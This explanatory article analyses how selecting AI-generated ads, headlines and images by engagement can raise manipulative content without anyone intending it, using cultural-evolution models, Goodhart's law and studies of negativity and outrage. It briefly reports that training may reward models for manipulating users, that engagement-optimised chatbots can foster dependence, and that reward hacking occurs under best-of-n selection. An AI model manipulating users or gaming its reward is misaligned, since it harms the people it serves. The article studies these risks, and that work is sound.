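# Manipulative AI content produced by audience selection rather than by design

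## What it means for an audience to select content

Audience selection is the process by which viewers' clicks, watch time, shares or purchases determine what platforms show more often, what other people copy, and what goes into training the next AI model. Newspapers and advertisers have long kept what sold and dropped what did not. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, has made it cheap to put out thousands of versions of one advertisement, video or post, so audiences have far more to choose among. If versions that deceive or frighten people hold attention better than honest ones, manipulative versions can come to make up most of what people see without anyone intending it.

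Suppose a company sells a sleep supplement and asks a language model for 500 versions of an advertisement. Most are dull, but a dozen falsely hint that a single bad night does lasting damage to the brain. The company shows each version to a couple of thousand people, and software keeps the versions that draw the most clicks. If the brain-damage versions win, the public sees them next week, and quite possibly no one at the company has read them.

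In this example, the *generator* is the language model together with its prompts and the people operating it. Each of the 500 advertisements is a *variant*, one of many versions of a piece of content made for the same purpose. Clicks are the *selection metric*, the measure that staff or software use to rank the variants. Watch time and sales are other common metrics. *Engagement* covers recorded audience behaviour more broadly, including clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. It differs from what people say they value, since a person can watch a video to the end and regret it. As a working definition, *manipulative content* influences people by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness in their judgement, rather than by giving them good reasons. Philosophers dispute this definition, particularly whether manipulation requires intent.

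### Variation, selection and inheritance

This framework comes from the study of cultural evolution, which treats songs, techniques and beliefs as changing over time somewhat as species do. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) lists three properties that such a process needs. Variation means that different traits exist within a population. Selection means that people adopt some traits more than others, so some become common and others fade. Transmission means that cultural information passes from one individual to another. For machine-made content, *inheritance* is a more useful word than transmission. It means that a winning variant's traits pass to later content, whether because a rival copies the advertisement, a marketer reuses the prompt or a developer retrains the model on the winners.

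The process needs variation, selection and inheritance. If all 500 advertisements are identical, choosing the ones with the most clicks changes nothing. If the company ignores the clicks and picks at random, the brain-damage versions stay as rare as they were at the start. Without inheritance, a frightening advertisement may well win this week, but next week's batch starts with the same mix of advertisements as this week's.

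Brinkmann and colleagues argued that machines already affect variation, transmission and selection: image generators add variants, chatbots pass knowledge on, and recommender systems (the software that ranks what appears in a feed) do much of the selecting. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, warn of feedback loops in which feeds built to maximise engagement keep reinforcing the same traits. They also describe a second kind of selection, in which people choose among the AI models themselves, by rating their answers during training or by preferring one product to another. This changes the generator as well as the content. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes a loop in which AI may increasingly mediate creation, transmission and selection together. These works are conceptual and do not measure how much manipulative content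 such a loop produces.

### A demonstration with music

The clearest demonstration that audience choice can shape content without a designer involves music rather than persuasion. In *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012) wanted to know how much of music comes from composers and how much from listeners' preferences, so they built DarwinTunes, a program that produced music without a composer.

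*On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012), from Imperial College London, describes a program that kept a population of 100 eight-second loops of sound, initially generated at random. Visitors to a website rated the loops in batches of 20 on a five-point scale from "I can't stand ..." to "I love it!". The program then paired the ten best-liked loops in each batch as parents and mixed musical elements from each pair, adding random mutations, to make 20 new loops. These replaced the whole batch, completing one generation. MacCallum and colleagues ran 2,513 generations with 6,931 listeners.

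The noise turned into music. Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, compared the music to electronic dance music in Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*, and thought the style might reflect the sort of people who visit such a site. In a separate test, listeners who did not know how old each loop was consistently preferred the later ones. The researchers also measured chord clarity and rhythmic complexity with music-analysis software, and both rose along with appeal.

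The loops' appeal climbed quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off. Scientific American reports that they were still short of the peak the researchers had estimated from chords and rhythm. To find out why, MacCallum and colleagues used the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to differences between offspring and parents. Most of the stall came from the second part. Listeners still had preferences, but the new loops differed too much from their parents to keep what had made the parents good. Splicing two loops together at random can break up combinations that only work as a whole, and a pleasing structure may not survive many mutations.

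This matters for AI-generated content. A marketer can copy a winning advertisement word for word, and a language model asked for ten more in the same style probably preserves more of what worked than random splicing does. A limit that stopped DarwinTunes early may therefore take effect much later for generated text.

*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* points out that features of culture that look designed can arise without selection, and cites the DarwinTunes study as an example of assuming otherwise. If songs grow simpler over decades of singing, for example, audiences may have picked the simple ones, or singers may remember simple songs better and simplify the rest without noticing. The DarwinTunes experiment partly answers this objection because the team also bred a pool of loops with no listener choice. By generation 100, New Atlas reports, the loops bred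 under listener choice scored much higher on chord clarity and rhythmic complexity, so the breeding program alone did not produce the effect.

The objection is stronger for generated content. A language model that tends to write alarming headlines will fill a feed with them even if readers are indifferent. Attributing the headlines to the audience's choices requires a control like the DarwinTunes pool, which uses the same generator but picks the surviving variants at random.

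The experiment also measured what its audience liked more directly than most commercial systems do. Its program selected content using listeners' considered ratings, while a click doesn't show whether someone liked the content.

### Four cases that differ in intent

The sleep-supplement company could arrive at the same false advertisement in four ways:

1. A copywriter designs it, knowing that the claim about brain damage is false and expecting it to sell.
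2. The generator produces it among 499 others. The copywriter reads the winner, sees that it won by frightening people with a falsehood, and runs it anyway.
3. The copywriter looks only at a table of click rates and keeps whatever is in the top row.
4. Nobody looks at the table. Software writes the variants, tests them, keeps the winners and writes the next batch from them.

Readers see the same words however the advertisement was produced. The ordinary idea of manipulation applies to a copywriter who designs the lie, and almost as well to one who knowingly keeps it. It applies poorly when the copywriter never asks why an advertisement won, or when software does everything. Those last two cases are the main subject here.

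Real cases are often hard to classify. Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign tested the subject lines of its fundraising emails on samples of supporters. One line, "I will be outspent", beat 17 other variants and raised more than $2.6 million, according to Bloomberg Businessweek (2012). The campaign's writers and analysts used to bet on which lines would win. One team member said they were "so bad at predicting what would win" that the failures only strengthened the case for more testing. Toby Fallsgraff, who ran the email operation, later told a conference that "we let our supporters design the program we were running", according to MediaPost.

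People who keep the winning lines without knowing why they won may later notice what those lines have in common. D'Agostino, a member of the digital team, said afterwards that the best lines were "uglier". The Harvard Gazette describes the two strongest, "I will be outspent" and "Some scary numbers", as playing on supporters' anxieties. "I will be outspent" was forecast to raise $2.5 million, against $545,000 for "Thankful every day". Once someone on the staff has noticed that pattern, continuing the same tests is a more knowing act, even though the procedure hasn't changed.

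It is also unclear whether these emails were manipulative. The message concerned Mitt Romney's real lead in large donations, and a worrying fact can be a good reason to give money. The campaign shows that selection favoured anxiety, but not that it favoured deceit.

At the automated end, *From Latent Influence to Language* (2026) presents a system that rewrites a message to spread further among a particular audience. It identifies features that the audience is susceptible to and works them into the text and pictures. Its version of a pet insurance advertisement for film enthusiasts mentioned "auditioning for an action movie", while the version for followers of the rocket company SpaceX said the insurance "came through like liftoff". The researchers varied the number of features from 1 to 100. As they added features, predicted spread rose and then flattened, while consistency with the original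 message generally fell. They chose six features for the film audience and ten for SpaceX, near the points where the curves bent.

Nobody would call the pet-insurance lines manipulative. People chose how many features to use, but the system found which changes of meaning would gain the extra reach. If appeals to the fear of a dying pet had spread best, the same procedure could have found those too.

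### What generative AI changes, and what it leaves alone

Testing what works on the public is at least a century old. Tabloid editors could watch newsstand sales, and mail-order advertisers could measure responses more precisely. *Scientific Advertising*, by the American copywriter Claude Hopkins (2012; first published 1923), describes "keyed" coupons, marked so that the advertiser could trace each reply to the advertisement that produced it. Large agencies recorded coupon returns for hundreds of product lines, sometimes for thousands of separate advertisements in a single line.

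The cost per reply could vary hugely between advertisements for the same product. For one five-dollar article, replies to the original advertisement cost 85 cents each. A second man submitted a version he thought was better, and its replies cost $14.20 each. A third version ran for two years at an average of 41 cents per reply. Advertisers learned from such figures how often their own judgement was wrong, which Hopkins estimated was "often nine times in ten".

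In advertising, successful methods were also inherited. Hopkins describes agencies as storehouses, where records of what had worked guided new staff after their predecessors left. He had also faced the problem of choosing a selection metric. An advertisement could draw many replies from people who would never buy, so he insisted on judging by cost per customer or per dollar of sale.

Generative AI mostly changes the quantity of content. A variant that once took a copywriter a morning now costs almost nothing to produce. Han and colleagues give the example of an image model producing hundreds of designs for an avocado-shaped chair in seconds. Feedback is also faster, since online clicks arrive within hours, while coupons came by post. Each of Hopkins's advertisements had to be written and typeset by hand, so at least two people had read every variant before the public did. Possibly no one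 has read every variant in a generated batch of 500. A copywriter's reluctance to print a lie was never a formal safeguard, but it gave some protection that cheap generation removes.

Human weaknesses are the same as they were in 1923, and cheaper writing does not make it cheaper to reach an audience. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, note that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it. The same applies to testing, since showing 1,000 variants 2,000 times each takes two million views, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Software that predicts the audience's response, as in *From Latent Influence to Language*, can avoid this expense. The predictor then determines which variants survive, and they may not be the ones people would have chosen.

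### Deliberate and unintended influence

The *International AI Safety Report* also separates intended from unintended influence. Its examples of intended influence include criminals who use AI-generated messages to extract money or sensitive information, and political actors who use AI to spread extremist views. For unintended influence, Bengio and colleagues cite studies of products that developers have optimised for engagement, such as some companion chatbots. These products can foster psychological dependence, reinforce harmful beliefs or encourage dangerous actions. Bengio and colleagues add that current training methods may reward models for manipulating users, although no developer asked for that.

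Manipulation can be defined as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion uses honest and rational arguments, so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. Researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice.

Bengio and colleagues' chapter on influence deals mainly with misuse. Its examples of unintended harm come largely from conversations between a person and a chatbot. In a feed or an advertising test, by contrast, thousands of strangers' clicks determine what the next person sees. They list the role of AI systems that distribute content, including social media platforms, among the subjects that need more research.

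They also found little systematic evidence, as of February 2026, that AI manipulation was widespread or especially effective outside the laboratory. AI companies investigating covert influence operations that used their models saw few signs that people widely shared the material, and only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. Both findings are reassuring about propaganda but bear less on audience selection. Operators of an influence campaign spread their chosen message whether or not the public responds to it, whereas a selected variant circulates because the public responded. A count of posts flagged as misleading also leaves out any advertisement that plays on people's fears without stating anything false.

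## How picking winners from many variants raises manipulation

In the sleep-supplement example, about 12 of every 500 variants made the false claim about brain damage. Assume that such a variant always draws the most clicks when it is in the test. A company that tests 10 variants then has a 22% chance of ending up with the lie, and a company that tests 100 has a 91% chance. Neither company is looking for the lie, but a larger test is more likely to include one of these rare variants, which the company then picks because it got the most clicks.

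Real variants differ by degree, and clicks depend on many things besides manipulation. A small statistical model can allow for both.

### One round of selection

Let a variant's engagement be

E = q + m + e

where q is honest appeal (a clear picture, a useful fact), m is manipulative pull, and e is luck, such as who happened to be online during the test. Each of the three follows a bell curve, or normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread: about two-thirds of variants lie within one standard deviation of the average. The three quantities are also independent, so a variant's honest appeal gives no clue to its manipulative pull. The company sees only E.

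The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent quantities add up, so E has a variance of 3 and a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73. The winner's average score is 1.73 times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists this maximum as 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.24 for 1,000. With 100 variants, the winner scores 4.34 on average.

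Honest appeal, manipulative pull and luck enter the sum in exactly the same way, so each supplies a third of the 4.34, or 1.45. The general rule for normally distributed quantities is

winner's expected m = Cov(m, E) / SD(E) × expected maximum of n draws

The covariance Cov(m, E) measures how much m and E rise and fall together. It equals 1 in this example because m counts fully towards E and is uncorrelated with the rest of E.

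| Variants tested | Expected maximum of n draws | Winner's expected manipulative pull |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.87 |

A variant 1.45 standard deviations above the mean is more manipulative than about 93% of its batch, although nobody measured manipulation. Each tenfold increase in the number of variants raises the winner's manipulativeness by less than the one before.

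Honest appeal rises by the same 1.45, so the winner is also a better advertisement in the ordinary sense. The audience gains overall only if a unit of honest appeal does more good than a unit of manipulation does harm.

Luck is often much larger than the model assumes. An advertisement with a true click rate of 1% gets 20 clicks from 2,000 views on average, but chance typically shifts the count by four or five. If the variants' true rates typically differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, or two clicks, chance affects the results more than twice as much as the advertisements' content does. Setting the standard deviation of luck at 3 gives roughly that ratio, and the winner of 100 variants then has an expected m of only 0.76. Noisy tests select only weakly for both honest appeal and manipulation. Showing each variant to nine times as many people would bring the standard deviation of luck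 back to 1 and raise the winner's expected m to 1.45. Better measurement therefore strengthens selection for manipulation whenever manipulation raises the metric, and the largest platforms can measure most accurately.

People may also dislike manipulation and click less. If each unit of manipulative pull lowers engagement by half a unit, so that E = q − 0.5m + e, the winner of 100 variants has an expected m of −0.84. The same procedure then tends to select an advertisement that is less manipulative than average.

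Manipulation can rise even when it has no effect on clicks. Suppose the generator's more vivid variants also tend to be more misleading, with a correlation of 0.5 between q and m, and people click only because of the vividness. Selecting for clicks then also selects for misleading content, and the winner of 100 variants is 0.89 standard deviations more manipulative than average.

### Inheritance and repeated rounds

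A single round changes which advertisement the company runs. For the next batch to start out more manipulative, the winner's traits have to pass on. The Price equation, which MacCallum and colleagues used to explain why DarwinTunes stalled, covers both steps. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Let w be a variant's relative success, meaning the number of its descendants divided by the average number. Then

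change in average m = Cov(w, m) + average of (w × Δm)

where Δm is the descendants' manipulative pull minus the original variant's. The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive when the more manipulative variants leave more descendants. The average on the right is the transmission term. It covers everything else, such as a language model toning down a claim each time it rewrites the advertisement.

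Best-of-n selection is an extreme case in which the winner has all the descendants. The selection term is then the winner's lead over its batch, which averages 1.45 with 100 variants. If the company asks for 100 more "in the style of the winner" and the new batch keeps half of that lead, the transmission term is about −0.72 and the average rises by about 0.72.

Animal breeders use a shorter formula, the breeder's equation:

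R = h² × S

S is the selection differential, the amount by which the chosen parents exceed their generation's average. The heritability h² is the fraction of that excess that reappears in the offspring, and R is the resulting change in the average. With S at 1.45 and h² at 0.5, R is again 0.72. *Dynamical BLUP modeling of reaction norm evolution, accommodating changing environments, overlapping generations* includes a version for several traits at once, which allows for traits that occur together, such as being vivid and being misleading in the writing above.

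Five rounds at this rate raise the average by about 3.6 standard deviations, if every new batch varies as much as the first. Fewer than one in 6,000 of the original variants were at least as manipulative as the average variant after the fifth round.

Testing in rounds also raises m far more than testing the same number of variants at once. After five rounds of 100 variants, the winner has an expected m of about 4.3. If the company tested all 500 in one batch, the winner's expected m would be 1.75. A single batch would need more than ten trillion variants to match the five rounds, though that figure should not be taken literally, since no real trait follows a bell curve that far out. The comparison does suggest that a company that rewrites its advertisements every week from the previous week's winner is at greater risk of producing manipulative ones than a company that runs a single enormous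 test.

Frank warns that the Price equation alone cannot follow a population through many rounds. It describes one step, and the next requires facts the equation doesn't supply. The figure of 3.6 depends on two such facts, constant heritability and renewed variation, which the example assumes. If the company instead copied the winner word for word, the average would rise once by the full 1.45 and then stop rising, because identical copies leave nothing to choose between.

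Critics such as Nowak and Highfield, whom Frank quotes, think the Price equation is empty and call it "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology". Frank agrees that it is an identity, true of any population by definition, but argues that it is useful because it separates selection from everything else. The critics have a point about advertisements, because the equation can't predict that manipulation will rise. Someone has to measure whether manipulative variants leave more descendants, and how much of the manipulation those descendants keep. *Price's equation made clear* adds that neither term has to be the larger.

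### Shifting views towards what scores well

Many systems never declare a single winner. A feed may show each post more or less often according to how well it did last time. Write π(t) for a variant's share of views in round t and w for its score. Then

π(t+1) ∝ π(t) · w

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiply each share by its score, then rescale the shares so that they add up to one. This is the same rule that Frank uses to define success in his derivation.

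If the 12 false sleep advertisements start with 2.4% of views and earn one and a half times as many clicks per view as the other 488, they have 16% of views after five rounds, 59% after ten and 99% after twenty. By then, almost everyone who sees one of the company's advertisements sees a false one, though still only 12 of the 500 are false.

Each round multiplies the ratio between two variants' shares by the ratio of their scores, so the gap grows exponentially. A smaller advantage only delays the result. If the false advertisements get 10% more clicks instead of 50%, they need 39 rounds to pass half of all views. If the scores never change and nobody adds new variants, the highest-scoring content eventually gets all the views, whatever the reason for its high score.

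### Generators retrained on what people picked

The same selection effect can also enter the generator through its training data. Midjourney, an image-generation service, offers four pictures for each request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB contains pictures that users enlarged this way, and developers can train new models on it.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where such a loop leads. In their model, the generator produces K outputs and a user picks one. The chance of picking output x is proportional to exp(r(x)), where the reward r(x) stands for how strongly x appeals to the user. The developer trains the next generator only on the picked outputs, and the cycle repeats. When K is very large, one cycle changes the probability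 p of producing x to

p(t+1)(x) = p(t)(x) × exp(r(x)) / average of exp(r)

This is the reweighting rule for views, with exp(r) as the score. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of exp(r) rises in every cycle by at least an amount proportional to how much it varies among the outputs. This variation eventually shrinks to zero, leaving a generator that produces only outputs with the highest reward the first generator could reach.

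They also found that t cycles have the same effect as one round of RLHF with the penalty set to 1/t. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings, and the penalty limits how far the model may move from where it started. Users who merely enlarge their favourite pictures therefore have the same effect as a developer who deliberately applies RLHF, with a penalty that weakens each cycle. If people pick outputs partly because they are manipulative, the loop will optimise for manipulation too.

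The proof has demanding assumptions:

- All users share one reward function, it never changes, and it has an upper limit.
- The first generator already produces top-reward outputs with some probability above zero.
- Each new generator reproduces the picked outputs' distribution perfectly.
- The developer trains on nothing except picked outputs.

No real system meets all of these assumptions. The second matters most for manipulation, because in the theorem retraining only makes existing outputs more or less common. It can't produce a deception that the first generator would never have written. Real models generalise from their training data, so a real loop might produce new deceptions, which the theorem doesn't cover.

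Small choice sets slow the process. When each winner is picked from four outputs (K = 4), as at Midjourney, no output's probability can grow more than fourfold in a cycle. Mixing reference data, such as human-made pictures, into the training set also limits the change. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the generator can move only a limited distance from the reference data if picked outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, or a quarter when K = 4. Even then, the average reward stays above that of the reference data.

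One of their small image experiments resembles unplanned manipulation. It used photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes. The simulated user chose pictures only by how confidently a classifier could label them, with no stated preference among the classes. The classes still became less balanced with each cycle, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When the researchers mixed in real photographs, the classes stayed roughly even and the reward still rose.

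Later papers relax the assumptions one at a time. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) considers people who pick outputs in bad faith, perhaps to damage a rival's model. Their choices can push the generator away from what genuine users want, and in the image experiments a limited amount of real data did not prevent this. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) allows users to have different tastes. The loop still settles down in that case if the developer mixes in reference data, according to a summary by Wei, Xie and colleagues in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026). They also cite work by Zhang and colleagues on several interacting models, where well-meant choices can backfire.

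Wei and colleagues drop the assumption that tastes are fixed and model users who gradually come to like whatever the generator shows them. With no reference data, the loop can end at any one of the possible outputs, depending on where it starts. They call this "winner lock-in". An early lead can matter more than what people wanted at the outset, so a frightening style that was common in the first year might persist because the audience has grown used to it. Their formal guarantee applies only when a single output already makes up more than half of what the generator produces and users' tastes are already close to it. With enough reference data, the system reaches the same mixture wherever it starts.

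### How far n variants can move the output

There is a limit to what one round of best-of-n selection can do. Researchers usually express it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical. For a generator whose operator keeps the best of n outputs,

KL divergence from the original generator ≤ log n − (n−1)/n

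with natural logarithms. The limit is about 1.4 for 10 variants, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as the exact value, is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even if selection returns the better output every time, the divergence is only log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice in a batch, as is usual with long texts.

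Raising the average of a normally distributed trait by d standard deviations requires a divergence of at least d²/2, so a limit of 3.6 allows manipulation to rise by at most 2.7 standard deviations, whatever metric the company uses to pick winners. The winner of 100 in the main example reaches only 1.45, because engagement depends partly on things other than manipulation. But the limit applies to each round separately, so a company that keeps rewriting its winners can raise manipulation further each time.

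### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. All four can occur in advertising tests if the goal is honest appeal and the measure is engagement.

The worked example shows regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the gap between the measure and the goal. The winner of 100 variants scores 4.34 on engagement and only 1.45 on honest appeal. When the company runs the winner again, the luck disappears and its engagement score falls to about 2.9, but the manipulative pull remains. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n selection to the winner's curse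 at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Manheim and Garrabrant regard regressional Goodhart as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches extreme cases where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary advertisements, a little more urgency might bring more clicks and do little harm. After five rounds of selection, the variants are unlike anything in the first batch, and the extra clicks may come from outright lies.

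Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on a feature that used to accompany quality. Genuine sales tend to have deadlines, for example, so advertisements with deadlines may be both popular and useful. A marketer who notices this and tells the generator to put a deadline in every advertisement will create false urgency. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example. Informative chatbot answers tend to be long, so software trained to predict people's ratings may learn to score long answers higher. Choosing the answers it scores highest then yields longer answers that are no better.

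In adversarial Goodhart, another party exploits the measure. For example, an advertiser writes for watch time because the feed ranks by it. This exploitation is intentional and does not depend on an accident of selection.

The harm from selection depends heavily on rare, extreme variants. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) splits a measure into the goal plus a discrepancy, or m + e in the advertising example. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, the measure loses its connection with the goal only very slowly as selection gets stricter. If the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that huge values are rare but not negligible, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scorers, in which case stricter selection does harm. The paper estimates that with heavy tails, keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation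 of 0.99995 between measure and goal to be safe. Keeping the best of 100 variants is a top-1% selection, and it's hard to believe clicks track honest appeal anywhere near that closely.

Online attention plausibly has heavy tails, since a few posts spread enormously and most barely spread. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that feedback between recommender systems and their users might be one cause. The bell-curve figures in the worked example may therefore understate how much selection raises manipulation. If an advertisement wins because one shocking claim outweighs everything else about it, its honest appeal is likely to be about average.

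Their main results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a version without that assumption. This version fits advertising better because the same vivid writing can add to both honest appeal and manipulation.

Picking a winner from more variants makes selection stricter, which can raise or lower true quality. Khalaf and colleagues describe four patterns: as selection gets stricter, quality may keep improving, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. Under the second pattern, a company that starts with small tests will see real improvement and have good reason to expect more from larger tests, even though those may lower quality.

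### When the argument fails

Selection can't raise manipulation if the variants are all equally manipulative. Even a partial reduction in variety helps. Halving the standard deviation of m from 1 to 0.5 cuts how far the winner of 100 variants is above average from 1.45 to 0.42, a drop of more than two thirds. A generator that reliably refuses to write false health claims removes the worst variants before any audience sees them. Selection itself also reduces variety, as in the theorem on retraining, unless someone keeps adding new variants.

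If new variants don't inherit from earlier winners, m doesn't build up from week to week. But the winner of each week's 100 variants still has an expected m of 1.45, and the winner is the variant the public sees.

The argument also fails if manipulation is independent of the selection metric, but zero correlation is not always enough. For example, half of 100 variants might be honest and half manipulative, with the same average engagement. If engagement is twice as variable among the manipulative ones, because most flop and a few spread widely, the top variant will almost always be manipulative. An operator who compared only the averages would miss this.

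When the connection is negative, selection benefits the audience. For the same advertisement, the connection can be positive on one metric and negative on another. The claim about brain damage might win on clicks but lose on sales after refunds, if enough buyers later discover that it was false.

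## Why attention often rewards manipulative content

Few studies directly test whether manipulative variants get more engagement than honest ones, because manipulation is hard to measure. Researchers usually count something easier, such as negative words, moral outrage, insults or links to unreliable websites, but none of these is the same as manipulation. The headline "Maker recalls car seat after two deaths" is alarming, but if it's true, it gives parents a good reason to act. A table of invented trial results deceives everyone who believes it, even though it contains no emotional language. And a careless reporter can publish a poor article without exploiting anybody.

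*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, cites a review in which 14 of 15 studies found more emotional argument in health misinformation than in factual information. Selecting for emotional content may therefore also favour some false content.

### Negative headlines

The best evidence on clicks comes from Upworthy, an American media company founded in 2012, whose editors practised audience selection by hand. They commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, then tested the few most promising on randomly assigned visitors. They watched the clicks on a dashboard and usually published the winner, though they sometimes chose a different headline. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the records of 32,487 such experiments from January 2013 to April 2015 in *The Upworthy Research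 Archive*.

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, and registered their hypotheses before they had access to the data. All the headlines in an experiment advertised the same story, so the comparison isolates the effect of the wording. In relative terms, each negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. One extra negative word would therefore raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%.

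This effect is too small for an editor to have noticed in a single test. The average headline in the data drew about 52 clicks, so a negative word added roughly one click, while chance alone typically shifts the count by seven. In the earlier example, the false sleep advertisements would need about 163 rounds to reach half of all views with a 2.3% advantage, compared with 39 rounds with a 10% advantage. Whole headlines can differ far more. In one experiment, 0.92% of viewers clicked a headline that asked them to imagine being raped at work, while 0.21% clicked a headline for the same story that appealed to people who "support our troops". But we can't tell from a single pair which difference between the headlines mattered.

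Different negative emotions also had different effects on clicks. Words expressing sadness raised clicks slightly, while words expressing joy lowered them. Words expressing fear also lowered clicks, contrary to the researchers' prediction, so the frightening sleep advertisement might not have won at Upworthy. The result for anger was inconclusive.

Matias (2024) reported that 22% of the experiments in the archive may not have assigned visitors at random, probably because a web cache kept serving everybody the same version until the cache expired. Seven research teams repeated their analyses without those experiments, and none of their findings changed materially. One of the teams had compared 24,333 pairs of headlines and also found that negative emotion words raise clicks. However, both results come from the same website in the same two years, so they don't show that readers elsewhere respond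 the same way.

### Moral outrage and sharing

Research on sharing has concentrated on moral-emotional words such as "kill" or "compassion", which express both a moral judgement and a feeling. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), Brady, Wills and colleagues studied tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets, a pattern they named moral contagion.

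Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced that result in the original data, but when they applied the method to six other collections of tweets, the effect appeared in only two. To show how easily large observational datasets yield false patterns, they also counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. That count predicted retweets better than the count of moral-emotional words did in five of the six collections.

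Later work has mostly supported the original claim but found a smaller effect. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, ran a pre-registered replication on 849,266 messages and found 15% more sharing per word. Pooling 27 studies from five laboratories gave 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 19%. Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, used a language model to detect moral content in the three original collections and Burton's six. Posts with moral content got more retweets in seven of the nine collections, often by a much larger margin than word lists had suggested. This second study is still in progress, and its model agreed with human coders only slightly more often than the word lists did (72% against 68–70%). The sizes of the two effects may not be comparable,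 because a word list counts words while a model classifies the whole post.

All of these are correlations, and fully answering the objection about X, Y and Z takes experiments rather than a better analysis of tweets. Brady and Van Bavel (2025) found that moral-emotional wording itself made people more willing to share a message, although it is easier to say you would share something than to do it. Participants saw people who share such messages as more committed to their own political side, but also as less open-minded and less worthwhile for the other side to talk to. Expressing outrage can therefore earn a partisan some standing among allies even when it persuades nobody.

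Clicking on a headline doesn't earn people standing with others, as sharing can, and moral words lowered the click rate at Upworthy. Robertson and colleagues point out that people read in private and share in public, so their motives for each may differ. Two companies could therefore start with the same 500 variants and end up with different content, one selecting outrage because it counts shares and the other selecting sadness because it counts clicks.

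How much hostility helps a post spread also depends on its subject. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, studied posts by news media and members of the US Congress. Hedrih (2025), in *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media*, reports that people shared posts about the opposing political group about twice as often as posts about their own. By contrast, *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* reports that in tweets about COVID-19 research, each positive word was associated with 7.5% more retweets, while negative words made no clear difference. A generator writing about party politics probably faces much stronger selection for hostility than one writing about medical research.

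### Insults and unreliable sources

A field experiment gives firmer evidence on rude and hostile posts. *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (ProMarket, 2025), written by one of the researchers, describes how 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed a browser extension that, for a random subset of them, hid posts and comments that software rated as toxic. Users in that subset spent about 9% less time per day on Facebook and clicked on fewer advertisements. The overall effect was modest, with a combined index of engagement on all three platforms falling by 0.054 standard deviations.

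The people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote posts that were less toxic, although the extension never hid anything they had written. This is a form of inheritance, because toxicity passes from the posts people read to the posts they write without anyone studying the most successful posts or copying a particular one.

Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) made the largest comparison for unreliable news in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*. They collected nearly 11 million posts with news links from seven platforms and scored the linked websites using ratings by fact-checkers, journalists and academics. They compared each user's posts with that user's other posts, so differences in follower numbers couldn't distort the result. Links to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more likes and reshares than links to the highest-quality ones.

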